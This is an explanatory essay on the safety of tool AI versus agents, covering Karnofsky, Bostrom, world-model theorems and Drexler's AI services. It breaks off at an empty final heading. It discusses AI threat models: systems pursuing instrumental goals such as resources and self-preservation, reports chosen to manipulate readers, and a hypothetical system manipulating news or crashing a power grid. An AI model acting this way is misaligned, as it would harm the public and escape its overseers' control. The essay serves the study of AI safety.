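# Whether tool AI remains safe once tasks require general-purpose planning and internal search

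## Tool AI and the argument against it

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that computes an answer or a plan and reports it, leaving people to decide whether to act on it. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. The distinction matters to AI safety because a tool seems to offer the benefits of very capable software without giving it the power to act. Critics reply that this works only while the software stays narrow. They argue that a system has to plan once it must handle many kinds of task, including tasks nobody built it for, and that a strong enough planner can do harm even if it only gives advice.

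### Karnofsky's proposal

LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the debate, credits the term "tool AI" to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group that wanted to work out how to give advanced AI goals friendly to humanity before anyone built it. One of his objections, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had assumed without argument that such an AI would have goals at all.

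Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program generates several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, or ignore it. The program doesn't depend on the driver's consent, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

He generalised the example into two steps. First, the software works out from a fixed body of data which action would maximise some parameter. Tools and agents do this in the same way and differ only in the second step. A tool summarises the calculation for a person, showing the action, its probable intermediate effects and other actions that scored well, while an agent executes the action. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent. Watson, the IBM program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*,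 spoke its answers aloud, but its operators could instead have had it list candidate answers with their scores.

Karnofsky had worked much of this out a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was more sympathetic to the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, went on by email to discuss a "Google Maps AGI", a route planner scaled up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software at or above the human level across intellectual tasks. In plain words, the program that Karnofsky sketched runs like this:

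```
work out from the user's request what counts as a good outcome
for each possible action:
    predict the outcome, using the data
    score the outcome
    remember the action if it beats the best so far
report the best action
```

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step would have to exceed what people and computers could already do. Tallinn replied that this step was the part that worried him, because all the unsolved problems could be hidden in it. He also pointed out that anyone could write a small "master" program that queries the predictor repeatedly and acts on the results. When asked whether this would be a trivial way to turn the tool into an agent, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely."

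Karnofsky called the machine enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He argued that the danger would come from greedy or malicious people, and that research on friendly goals for machines would do little about them. In 2012 he responded similarly to the worry that some team would build an agent to outrun its rivals, writing that the remedy was security against reckless teams. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it, and people can automate that step later, once they have seen it work.

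### Tools, oracles and agents

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a tool differently, as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, describes the three other types he compared it with. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly towards distant objectives.

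Oracles and tools overlap, which has caused much confusion. An oracle may have no goals, in which case it is a tool in Bostrom's sense, or it may be an agent whose builders let it act only by answering. Karnofsky meant the second kind when he insisted that his proposal was not an oracle. The oracles he had read about were either boxed agents with hostile goals or agents carefully designed to want to be helpful, and Google Maps has neither kind of goal.

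Karnofsky's definition depends on who carries out the action, and Bostrom's on whether the designers aimed at goal-directed behaviour. *Superintelligence 15* treats these as separate scales, oversight and goal-directedness. Its example of a system low on both is a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes popular science books, without supervision and without working towards any outcome. An oracle with goals of its own is the reverse case, since it is goal-directed but may never do anything except print text.

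Karnofsky's definition is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a person stands between the output and the action. If a tool AI is any system that reports and leaves the decision and the action to people, then the disputed question of whether something inside it works like a goal remains open and has to be investigated in each case.

### Degrees of agency

Few systems are purely tools or purely agents. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the AI safety organisation LawZero for a highly capable system without goals, divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means favouring one outcome over another,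 all else being equal, as a chess engine favours winning. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

The scheme is of practical interest because a designer might limit one component while increasing another. How much this would improve safety is less certain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the same design, claims that eliminating any one of the three would be enough to mitigate most kinds of loss of control. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that it would reduce the risk substantially.

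Another dimension is generality, the range of tasks that one system can do, including tasks it was not built for. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists it alongside autonomy (how far a system acts without a person approving each step), efficacy (roughly, the power to affect its surroundings) and the complexity of a system's goals. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out that researchers have not agreed on what an AI agent is, but these dimensions can be varied separately. Its experiments vary an AI's autonomy while keeping its generality, efficacy and goal complexity the same.

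Four familiar kinds of software show how widely these definitions apply. A route planner is easy to classify as a tool because it does one job and the driver steers the car. Even so, a commenter on *Superintelligence 15* classed GPS assistants and industrial robots as genies, presumably because they take a command and wait for the next.

A constraint solver is a program that takes a list of conditions and looks for a solution that satisfies all of them. Given the shifts, leave days and rest periods of a hospital's nurses, for example, it looks for a workable rota. It may search an enormous number of combinations, and the same solver can also make school timetables. But somebody has to specify each problem in full, and the solver stops when it has produced a solution. It is a fairly versatile tool, and its powerful search does not make it an agent.

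Self-driving cars are agents by any of these definitions. They are highly autonomous, since they steer and brake in traffic without a passenger approving each turn, but they only drive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses autonomous driving as an example of a narrow agent that people might operate safely, as long as its limited abilities keep the risk of losing control small.

A chatbot that writes plans is hard to classify. When asked how to launch a product or evacuate a building, it produces a list of steps, which a person then follows or discards. That makes it a tool under Karnofsky's schema, but it is very general and its goal-directedness is unclear. A language model that has only learned to predict text has no goals as a predictor, according to Fornasiere and colleagues, but developers can easily add them through further training or a scaffold. A scaffold is ordinary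 code that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to other software. Tallinn's "master" program was one. With a scaffold, the same model that gives advice in one product can book the venue and pay the supplier in another.

### Search, planning and training

A route planner searches by generating candidate routes and keeping those that score best on an objective, such as travel time. Planning is search over sequences of actions, and it requires predicting what each action would cause. The part of a system that makes these predictions is its world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the world model for the board game Go is about a page of code stating the rules, which programmers can write by hand. Nobody has such code for a business or a city, so a system that plans for either must learn its world model from data, and will get some of it wrong. A general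 planner is a system that can plan for goals across many domains, so its world model must cover those domains.

Plans for very different goals often share steps, because money, computing power and not being switched off help with almost any project. Things that a system pursues because they help with many other goals are called instrumental goals. Tallinn worried that a machine that only answers questions might, if given a hard enough one, convert more and more of the planet into computing hardware to produce or test the answer. Karnofsky replied that his program had no code that could do this, and that it could suggest acquiring hardware but a person would have to agree.

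That reply assumes that people write the code, as Karnofsky expected in 2011. He observed that most useful superhuman programs had come from humans who worked out the right algorithm and ran it on fast hardware, and that few had taught themselves from the rules and a goal. He thought general intelligence would probably arrive the same way. The developers of the 2020s chatbots instead wrote a training procedure that adjusted billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs scored well. They can read every one of those numbers but cannot say what steps the network goes through.

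Much of that training is reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs according to the reward that follows them. The reward may come from human ratings or from a program that imitates them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this training as a search through possible policies (rules for choosing what to do in each situation) for one that earns the most reward. The trained network may then carry out a search of its own whenever someone uses it. This is internal search, which the network performs within its own computation and which no programmer wrote.

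### The five premises

Several writers built up the case against tool AI piece by piece. It comes down to five premises.

1. Versatile software must plan. Programmers can write out a procedure for one fixed kind of problem, but they cannot do so for tasks that nobody has foreseen. A system that handles such tasks has to find the steps itself, by predicting where they would lead. Bostrom's contrast is between software whose programmers specify the solution and software that searches for one.

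2. Strong planning finds solutions nobody intended. A search returns whatever scores highest, and no objective lists everything that people care about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of an AI with the goal of making deadly diseases less prevalent. Eliminating all life would bring the prevalence to zero. A weak search is unlikely to come up with a workable plan of that kind, and a stronger one covers more of the possibilities.

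3. Human review does not reliably catch these solutions. *Tools versus agents*, an early response to Karnofsky, observes that the winning plan will not read "kill all humans". It will tell people to run some algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and email a politician, and they will have to rely on the software's own summary of what follows. *Superintelligence 15* adds a difficulty that arises even with an honest system. A summary of the future leaves out nearly everything, and a system that is wrong about what people value does not know which details to mention.

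4. Training can produce search and goals inside the system. Karnofsky's safeguard needs a programmer who can find the instruction to execute and put an instruction to report in its place. A trained network has no such line to edit. If it has learned to search for outputs that serve some objective, its reports may be among those outputs, and it may select them for their effect on the reader.

5. Demand favours systems that plan and act. Someone who has to approve every step costs money and slows the work down. Tallinn suggested to Karnofsky that rival groups would be under enormous pressure to cut the time their systems spend waiting for the next human interaction, and the essayist Gwern Branwen later made a full economic argument of the idea. If the premise is right, tools lose ground to agents even where the tools are safe.

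A critic of tool AI does not need all five claims. Someone who doubts that networks learn goals can still think a hand-written planner would give dangerous advice, because that requires only planning, unintended solutions and weak review. Someone who trusts human reviewers to reject every bad plan may still worry that companies will stop paying for the reviewers.

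## Whether versatile software has to plan

The first premise draws on chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom compares two ways of writing a program. In the classical way, the programmer understands the task well enough to set out every step. With AI techniques, the programmer can leave part of the thinking to the software. At the extreme, the programmer states only a formal criterion of success, and the software searches until it finds a solution that meets it.

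Bostrom was answering the suggestion that people could avoid building general AI by writing more and more ordinary programs. He thought the economy contained far too many kinds of task for that. Some tasks would change and new ones would appear before the programmers finished. Software that could pick up new tasks by itself would have a great advantage, but he argued that it would have to learn, reason and plan across many domains.

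### When the procedures run out

The first version of a program for travellers whose flights have been cancelled might book the next flight on the same route with the same airline. A programmer can specify this completely: look up the later departures, take the earliest one with a free seat and issue the ticket.

The airline then wants the program to use partner airlines and connecting airports. There are too many itineraries to write out, so the programmer replaces the lookup with a search that generates itineraries and ranks them by arrival time. The software now finds solutions that nobody listed, but the programmer has still specified the problem. The code defines what an itinerary is, which flights can make one up and what makes one itinerary better than another. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is the same kind of program.

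Next, travellers ask for help in reaching a meeting on time. A train may be quicker than any flight, or two stranded colleagues could share a hired car. The programmer can add a procedure for each case, and combining narrow programs like these might handle many requests. But the procedures interact. The train won't help someone whose suitcase is already on a plane, nor will the car if neither colleague has a driving licence. Thirty yes-or-no facts like these can combine in more than a billion ways.

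Finally, a traveller asks the program to make sure a contract gets signed by Friday. The best answer may be to ask the client for an electronic signature and cancel the trip. Nobody wrote a procedure for that, because nobody expected the program to deal with contracts. To handle the request, the software has to work out for itself which actions affect the outcome, and that requires planning unless some other process can do the same job.

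Some researchers have thought that software can be versatile without planning. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action without any internal representation. Later developers trained "model-free" systems, which learn what to do without a built-in predictor of consequences, and some handle a wide range of tasks. If reacting well is enough, versatile software need not predict anything, and the first premise of the case against tool AI fails.

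### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematical answer to Brooks in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an environment with a finite number of states. At each step an agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with some probability. For every state and action, a world model gives an estimate of the probability of each possible next state, to within some margin of error.

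The goals are simple. An agent may have to reach a certain state at the next step, reach it eventually, or take a certain action now. Sub-goals can form sequences, and an agent can sometimes meet a goal by completing any one of several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine by a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, so a twelve-step repair gives a depth of 12.

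An agent in this setting is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes the history and a goal and returns the next action. Its failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy on any goal up to depth n. If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The paper's definition of an agent also covers many tools. A program that recommends the next step to a person, who then takes it, fits the definition because it maps histories and goals to actions. The mathematics is the same whether a person or a motor carries out the recommendation.

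Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can query such a policy can compute an estimate of P from its choices, and that the error is at most

```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

The following values show how the bound behaves.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | about 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | about 0.075 |
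| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | about 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | about 0.015 |

When the true probability is 0.5, the policy gives only a rough estimate of it at a depth of 11, but narrows it to between about 0.43 and 0.57 at a depth of 101. Greater depth can also make up for lower reliability. A system that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 101 must contain about as much information as one that achieves nine-tenths of it at depth 11.

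For rare events the guarantee is much weaker. When P is 0.01, an error of 0.015 is larger than P, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound. A system could handle goals a hundred steps deep without having learned that one of its actions has a disastrous result one time in a hundred. Reducing the error to a tenth of P would require a goal depth of about 22,000. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a competent planner has learned about unlikely accidents, which someone relying on its advice would badly want to know about.

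### How choices reveal predictions

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. For example, suppose a robot arm picks up a cup on 70% of its attempts. It will make ten attempts, always with the same movement. Before it starts, it must press one of two buttons. The left button sets it the goal of succeeding at most r times, and the right button sets it the goal of succeeding more than r times.

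When r is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35 and the chance of more than six is 0.65, so a good policy presses the right button. When r is 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62 and the chance of more than seven is 0.38, so it presses the left. An observer who raises r from 0 to 10 and sees the choice switch at 7 can infer that the arm's success rate is near 0.7. The robot needs information about that probability to choose well at every setting, even though it has never stated one.

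The switching point is less certain for an imperfect agent. A failure rate of 0.4 allows it to press the wrong button when r is 7, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62, so it might switch at 8. More attempts reduce this uncertainty, so the bound shrinks as the goals get deeper.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make them more competent. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error of the recovered model fell at the rate expected from the theorem. This happened even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. The method therefore appears more robust than the proof guarantees, at least in an environment this small.

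The authors see a safety benefit in this. If a capable system must contain a world model, supervisors might extract that model and use it to check the system's plans, including in domains that people understand poorly. Nobody has yet done this for anything like a business or a city, and the authors leave developing scalable methods to future work.

### Many tasks of one step

The theorem applies only to goals with more than one step. If every goal is to reach some state immediately, an agent can do as well as possible by knowing only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. For example, if one of two levers opens a door more often than the other, the agent should pull that lever whether it works 51% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that we can't infer useful limits on any of the probabilities from the choices of such a myopic agent.

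The first premise therefore needs tightening. A system can be very versatile even if each of its tasks takes only one step. A program might label photographs, detect fraudulent payments and sort letters without ever needing to predict what its outputs would cause. The mathematical reason to expect a world model comes from tasks in which early actions determine what later actions can achieve. The traveller's contract is such a task, and so is most of the work of running a project.

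The myopic result also explains a weakness in Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem", which many readers took to show that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a constant response, which requires no model, can be enough for immediate control. Constant policies fail when a task requires coordination over several steps.

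### Chance, hidden states and uneven ability

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. Neither assumption fits a chatbot, which usually samples its words at random and has access only to what people type or connect to it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. Randomness also reduces accuracy somewhat. With an even chance, a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 201, the largest possible error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never randomises.

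Cifuentes's result for hidden states is harder to believe at first, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The proof requires only one informed choice, at the beginning. After pressing a button, the agent can wander at random until the relevant situation has come up often enough. It must know the odds to press the right button, but it does not need to know where it is, and it may achieve its goal without noticing.

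Cifuentes acknowledges that this depends on how the goals are set up. The goals have no deadline, and penalizing slowness might make the theorem false. They also refer to the true state of the environment. If they referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same to the agent, it could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying probabilities.

Nayebi studied tests that do refer to observations, and he required good performance only on average rather than on every goal. He proved that an agent with a good average must distinguish between histories after which the odds clearly favor opposite bets, so it needs memory and some ability to predict. Its choices may still not reveal the probabilities, because a 60% chance and a 90% chance of an event both justify betting that it will happen. Nayebi constructed pairs of environments in which the odds differ but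 every best bet is the same. He could recover the odds only by adding bets against lotteries with known chances.

Nayebi concludes that "Necessity is task-relative", meaning that a system must represent the distinctions its tasks test but may ignore the rest. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) contains a related theorem about agents that are competent across a range of tasks in a shared environment. Such an agent's policy encodes a partial world model with bounded error.

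Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also study uneven ability in *World Models in Pieces*. They doubt that any realistic agent has a single failure rate across all goals. They proved that an imperfect agent that never randomises and looks only at the present state will exceed any given failure rate below 100% on some sufficiently deep goal. This obstacle is less general than it sounds, because such an agent cannot keep track of which sub-goals it has completed, which is why Richens and colleagues allowed their agents to use the whole history.

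Lu and colleagues' practical point is more persuasive. A task on the web may depend on one critical step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form, while errors elsewhere make no difference. They therefore propose to certify a system's knowledge one step at a time. When a step passes and the system's failure rate is very low, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. However, their procedure requires the true probability as an input. An evaluator can use the procedure to check whether a system understands a step whose probability is already known, but not to learn the probability for an unfamiliar step.

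### A model without a search

These results support much of the first premise. Versatile software that succeeds at long tasks must contain predictions about the effects of actions, at least for the steps on which those tasks depend. The results do not establish that the software has goals of its own, or that it would prefer one outcome to another without a request, because in each theorem somebody supplies the goal from outside.

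They also do not establish that the software searches. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have shown that the policy contains a world model, and have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes three ways of using knowledge about the world. A system may plan with it when a request arrives, developers may use it as a simulator in which a policy practises beforehand, or training may build it into a policy that responds directly. Only a system of the first kind has to compare candidate actions when the request arrives.

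In principle, a policy could be a giant table listing the right action for every history and every goal. An observer could extract a world model from the table by offering it bets, even though using the table only requires looking up entries. But nobody could build one, because there are too many possible goals. Cifuentes calculated how quickly their number grows with their depth. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has roughly 2^400 goals if each goal consists of two alternatives that are two steps deep. A versatile system therefore has to generalise from a tiny fraction of the cases. It might do so by searching, or by learning shortcuts that give nearly the same answers, and researchers have to measure how far the shortcuts can go.

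### How much search adds

Board games give the cleanest measurements of what search adds, because the same trained network can play with or without it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero combined a network that suggested moves and judged positions with a tree search that used the network to look ahead. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reported an Elo rating of 5,185 for the whole program and 3,055 for the network when it played its highest-rated move without search. The difference is 2,130 points, and a lead of only 200 means winning about three games in four.

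The network was still a very strong player on its own. Its rating was close to the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo that had used search to beat the European champion, Fan Hui. But the network's skill also came from search. During training, the full program looked ahead at every move, and the developers adjusted the network to predict which moves the search would select.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters on 10 million chess games. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster strength. It used no explicit search and chose the legal move to which it gave the best score. It learned from scores produced by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that does search, and it remained weaker than Stockfish. Such a network may carry out some search internally, but playing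 strength alone cannot show whether it does.

In both games, training compressed much of what search finds into direct responses, though searching during play still improved play. Training had the advantage of fixed rules and as many computer-generated examples as developers could pay for. A company that wants advice about an unfamiliar contract has no equivalent of Stockfish to label millions of similar contracts. Learned shortcuts should be less reliable there, which gives developers a reason to let the system consider alternatives before it answers.

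Language models now do something like this by writing out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could answer immediately or reason at length first. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, Anthropic reported a score of 23.3% for immediate answers and 61.3% with extended reasoning. On a test of following simple instructions, its score rose only from 90.8% to 93.2%. The extra reasoning helped far more on problems that take many steps, although the instruction-following score was already above 90% and had little room to rise.

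Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, varied the length of the reasoning more directly. Whenever their model was about to finish, they could replace the ending with the word "Wait" to make it continue. This raised its score on the same competition from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of thirty. Models also use written reasoning to do arithmetic and keep track of intermediate results, so the improvements reflect longer computation in general, and only part of them comes from search, in which the model tries alternatives and rejects those that fail.

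## Whether many narrow services can replace one general planner

The argument so far has assumed that one system handles all the tasks. But a construction company can build a bridge even though no employee could do every part of the job. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought AI could be general in the same way. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described a large collection of programs with limited jobs that together could do any task, including developing more programs. He called this comprehensive AI services, using "comprehensive" to mean the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence. If he was right, people could have versatile AI without building a general planner.

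His proposal is wider than tool AI because it includes agents with small jobs as well as services that only report to people. A self-driving car, for example, counts as a service even though it acts without asking anyone. In his view, a service is safe mainly because its task is limited.

### What a service is

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler's standard example is translation, in which the system takes a sentence in one language, returns it in another, and is then finished. Knowing some chemistry or philosophy might help the system translate better, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the sentence it was given. A system can therefore have a detailed world model and still provide a very narrow service.

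Developers can limit a service in several ways. If a translation service is scored only on the sentence it has just translated, training gives it no reason to affect anything that happens next year. Deadlines limit how long it can compute. Developers can also withhold information, which the service then can't use or pass on to other services. They can also subtract points for using computing power. Any part of the translation network that plans driving routes would then lower the score without ever raising it, so training would tend to remove it. Drexler compared this to engineering a race car, which becomes less useful for carrying passengers as it gets faster. He concluded that stronger optimisation could make a service narrower and safer.

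That conclusion holds only if the objective is limited in time and scope and penalises wasted resources and side effects. With an open-ended objective such as making money, extra abilities are worth the resources they use, so the argument supports the opposite conclusion.

Drexler's prediction that services would be narrow has also held up poorly. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Modern chatbots translate well and can also plan a route or write software, because developers found it worthwhile to train one network on all kinds of text and use it for many products. Someone who builds a translation service on such a network can limit what the network is asked and what it is connected to, but it keeps most of its other abilities.

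### New services on demand

Like the travel program's procedures, a fixed collection of services would fail on requests that nobody foresaw. To handle such requests, Drexler proposed including a service that develops new services.

He pictured tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor. When a request arrives, the system looks for a tile that covers it. Suppose someone wants to translate Faroese contracts and no service does this, but one translates Danish contracts. A service that adapts existing models could retrain the Danish one on Faroese documents. If no similar service existed, research and development services would design, train and test a new model. These services cover much larger regions, but they are slower and more expensive.

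The method depends on recognising what kind of task is being requested. The traveller's request to get a contract signed by Friday mentions flights and a meeting, so it resembles other travel requests. Some component has to work out why the traveller was making the trip to arrive at the electronic signature. Drexler's list of services includes interpreting requests, suggesting solutions and asking for clarification. Either those services work out the purpose of the trip, or they ask enough questions that the traveller does that reasoning.

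### Learning, competence and goals

A system that can develop any service sounds much like the self-learning planner that critics of tool AI worry about. Drexler replied that this impression comes from thinking about people, in whom learning, competence and goals go together.

We call people intelligent both for learning quickly, as a child does, and for solving hard problems, as an expert does. An expert given a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve those problems. Software developers routinely separate learning from problem-solving by training a network and then releasing a fixed copy that learns nothing further. Even a network trained by reinforcement learning works without rewards once training ends. A maker of self-driving cars can keep the software that learns separate from the software that drives by collecting data from the whole fleet, training a new version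 centrally and testing it before sending it to every car.

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite it to warn that a highly intelligent machine might pursue something worthless or terrible, but Drexler pointed out that it also allows one whose only goal is to translate a single sentence. Such a machine would gain nothing from acquiring a data centre, because it would finish the job before the investment paid off. Instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, are a danger mainly when the final goal concerns the distant future.

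Learning and competence are less cleanly separated than they were in 2019. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Some later agents also keep notes from one session to the next. Developers can still test the fixed network and delete the notes, but tests before release cover less of what the system will later be able to do.

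### Building a bridge

Drexler used engineering design to show how services could share a large project. In a bridge project, for example, one service would talk to the town council about traffic, money and shipping. A second service turns the answers into a technical specification. A design service generates candidate bridges, simulators score them, and the process repeats. The council receives several good designs with their costs and risks, and chooses one. Other services then order materials, schedule the work and inspect it.

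Each job has a clear end, but the jobs affect one another. Suppose one service designs a bridge's deck and another designs its foundations. The deck costs $12 million with three short spans and $20 million with one long span, so the deck service recommends three. Three spans need two piers in the river, which the foundation service prices at $6 million each, bringing the total to $24 million. A single span needs no piers, so the total stays at $20 million. Both services calculated correctly, but the deck service's recommendation makes the whole bridge $4 million more expensive.

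A design service that scores complete bridges would avoid that mistake, but timing is harder. Suppose the law forbids work in the river while fish are spawning, and the steel takes nine months to make. If the builders wait for the ground survey before ordering steel, they will miss the building season. If they order early, the survey may force a design change and waste the steel. Choosing well means predicting how the law, the factory and the riverbed will affect one another over the next year, and none of the specialist services does that kind of planning across several domains.

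A human project manager could coordinate the services that design a bridge, using their advice. The manager would then be the general planner, and the design software would remain a tool AI. A company that builds many similar bridges could instead have a programmer write down the order of the steps, but a fixed order wouldn't help with problems the programmer didn't foresee. Otherwise the company needs software that coordinates the other services. Drexler accepted this, writing that a complete system would include a coordinating service and that it would do what people might have expected of a well-behaved AGI agent.

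### The coordinating component

A critic can answer that whatever coordinates the services is itself a general planner. Drexler's best reply is that coordinating specialists takes little of their specialist knowledge. The manager of a chemical plant, for example, doesn't need to be able to invent a new synthesis. There could also be one coordinator for bridges and another for drug research, each with its own budget and end date, and other services could criticise their plans.

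Delegating to narrow services reduces what a coordinator must know, but the coordinator still has to predict consequences. The bridge coordinator can leave the load on a pier to a simulator, but must know that a late survey might make the steel useless. The world-model theorem applies to a policy whatever it is made of, so a collection of services that reliably achieves goals that require many steps must contain the relevant predictions, just as a single network would. The theorem doesn't specify where in the collection those predictions are, so they could be spread across the services, with only a rough model of the project in the coordinator.

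Separate coordinators would handle familiar kinds of project. A request that fits none of them would go to whatever service builds new coordinators, and that service would have to interpret the request. Drexler noted that services that develop other services must also be developed, and called the resulting regress "loopy, not infinite". This avoids an endless chain, but some component in the loop still has to interpret tasks that nobody foresaw, or get a person to explain them.

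Drexler observed that organisations with specialised staff already achieve things no individual could. But those specialists are people, who all have general intelligence. A welder who notices the river rising will warn the crane operator, even though flood monitoring is somebody else's job. A welding program won't do this unless somebody designed it to. Companies therefore show that dividing labour among general intelligences works extremely well, but they are much weaker evidence that a collection of narrow programs would cope with surprises.

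### Assembled and integrated systems

Scott Alexander's 2019 *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex was sympathetic to Drexler but raised a related doubt. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from. People handle them with common sense, which draws on experience of thousands of other subjects. According to the review, Drexler agreed that such tasks might require fairly complete world models, reasoning across many domains and learning on the fly. He still counted the resulting system as a service, because he didn't think it had to be an agent.

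That concedes much of the first premise, because it allows at least one component to have general abilities and relies on limiting the task that component receives.

Integrated systems can also do better because knowledge from one task helps with another. A collection of programs that each translate in one direction would need 9,900 programs to cover every pair of 100 languages. In 2016 Google researchers trained a single network on several languages. After learning from Portuguese–English and English–Spanish examples, it could translate Portuguese into Spanish without any examples of that pair. Separate programs could have produced a similar result by translating through English, but they would have had no shared representation to improve. Drexler noted that Google's system seemed to represent meaning independently of any particular language.

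He also argued for separate components using the example of a self-driving car. A car trained only on roads may learn little about children chasing balls, because they are rare on roads and common in playgrounds. It would be safer if it could also use a component trained on human behaviour in general. This is a good argument for reusing components, and engineers could test that component separately. But the component would help because its training covered more than driving.

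Scott Alexander also asked on Slate Star Codex whether agents might be easier to train than services. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, and a system that practised in a simulated world might develop agent-like drives before anyone had assembled an equivalent set of services. He also asked whether thinking can be separated from agency at all, since people think partly by deciding which book to read or whom to ask. In a drug programme, a service that only analyses the data it is given will probably learn more slowly than one that chooses the next experiment. Developers could limit the second service to fifty experiments, but it would still be choosing actions for their consequences. Alexander left both questions open and said he had no firm view on whether services or agents were more likely.

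### Outcomes that no part represents

Even if every service does its own job, together they can produce a result that nobody asked for. Suppose the bridge designer generates 1,000 candidates that would each cost $20 million, and a second service estimates their costs with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $1 million. The designer selects the candidate with the lowest estimate, which will typically be about $16.8 million. The council then expects a saving of more than $3 million that doesn't exist, although neither service was built to mislead anyone. A stronger search increases the error. With a million candidates, the lowest estimate would typically be about $15.1 million.

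A second, independent estimate of the winning design would expose the error, since it would come out near $20 million on average. Drexler relied heavily on checks like this. He argued that services with different knowledge and roles would find it hard to collude, and that some could be assigned to criticise others. However, two estimators trained on the same old construction bids may make the same mistakes without colluding, in which case the second estimate would do little to expose the error.

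The inflated saving is an accident, but a collection of services can also drift steadily in one direction. Developers keep the versions of a service that clients like and discard the rest. If clients prefer optimistic estimates, later versions will become more optimistic, even if no service has the objective of pleasing them. Drexler called such system-wide tendencies "tropisms", after the growth of plants towards light. He thought a collection would show tropisms towards self-preservation and acquiring resources, since useful services stay in operation and receive more hardware. He compared the collection to the world economy and thought it a mistake to conclude that either has a will of its own.

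Drexler was less confident that the tendencies would always be harmless. He called unintended agent-like behaviour a real concern and asked for more research on how to avoid it. He also wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. One of his examples is a reinforcement-learning system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. Such a system could use other AI services, including a translation service that does nothing except translate.

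### Fixed operations and open-ended ones

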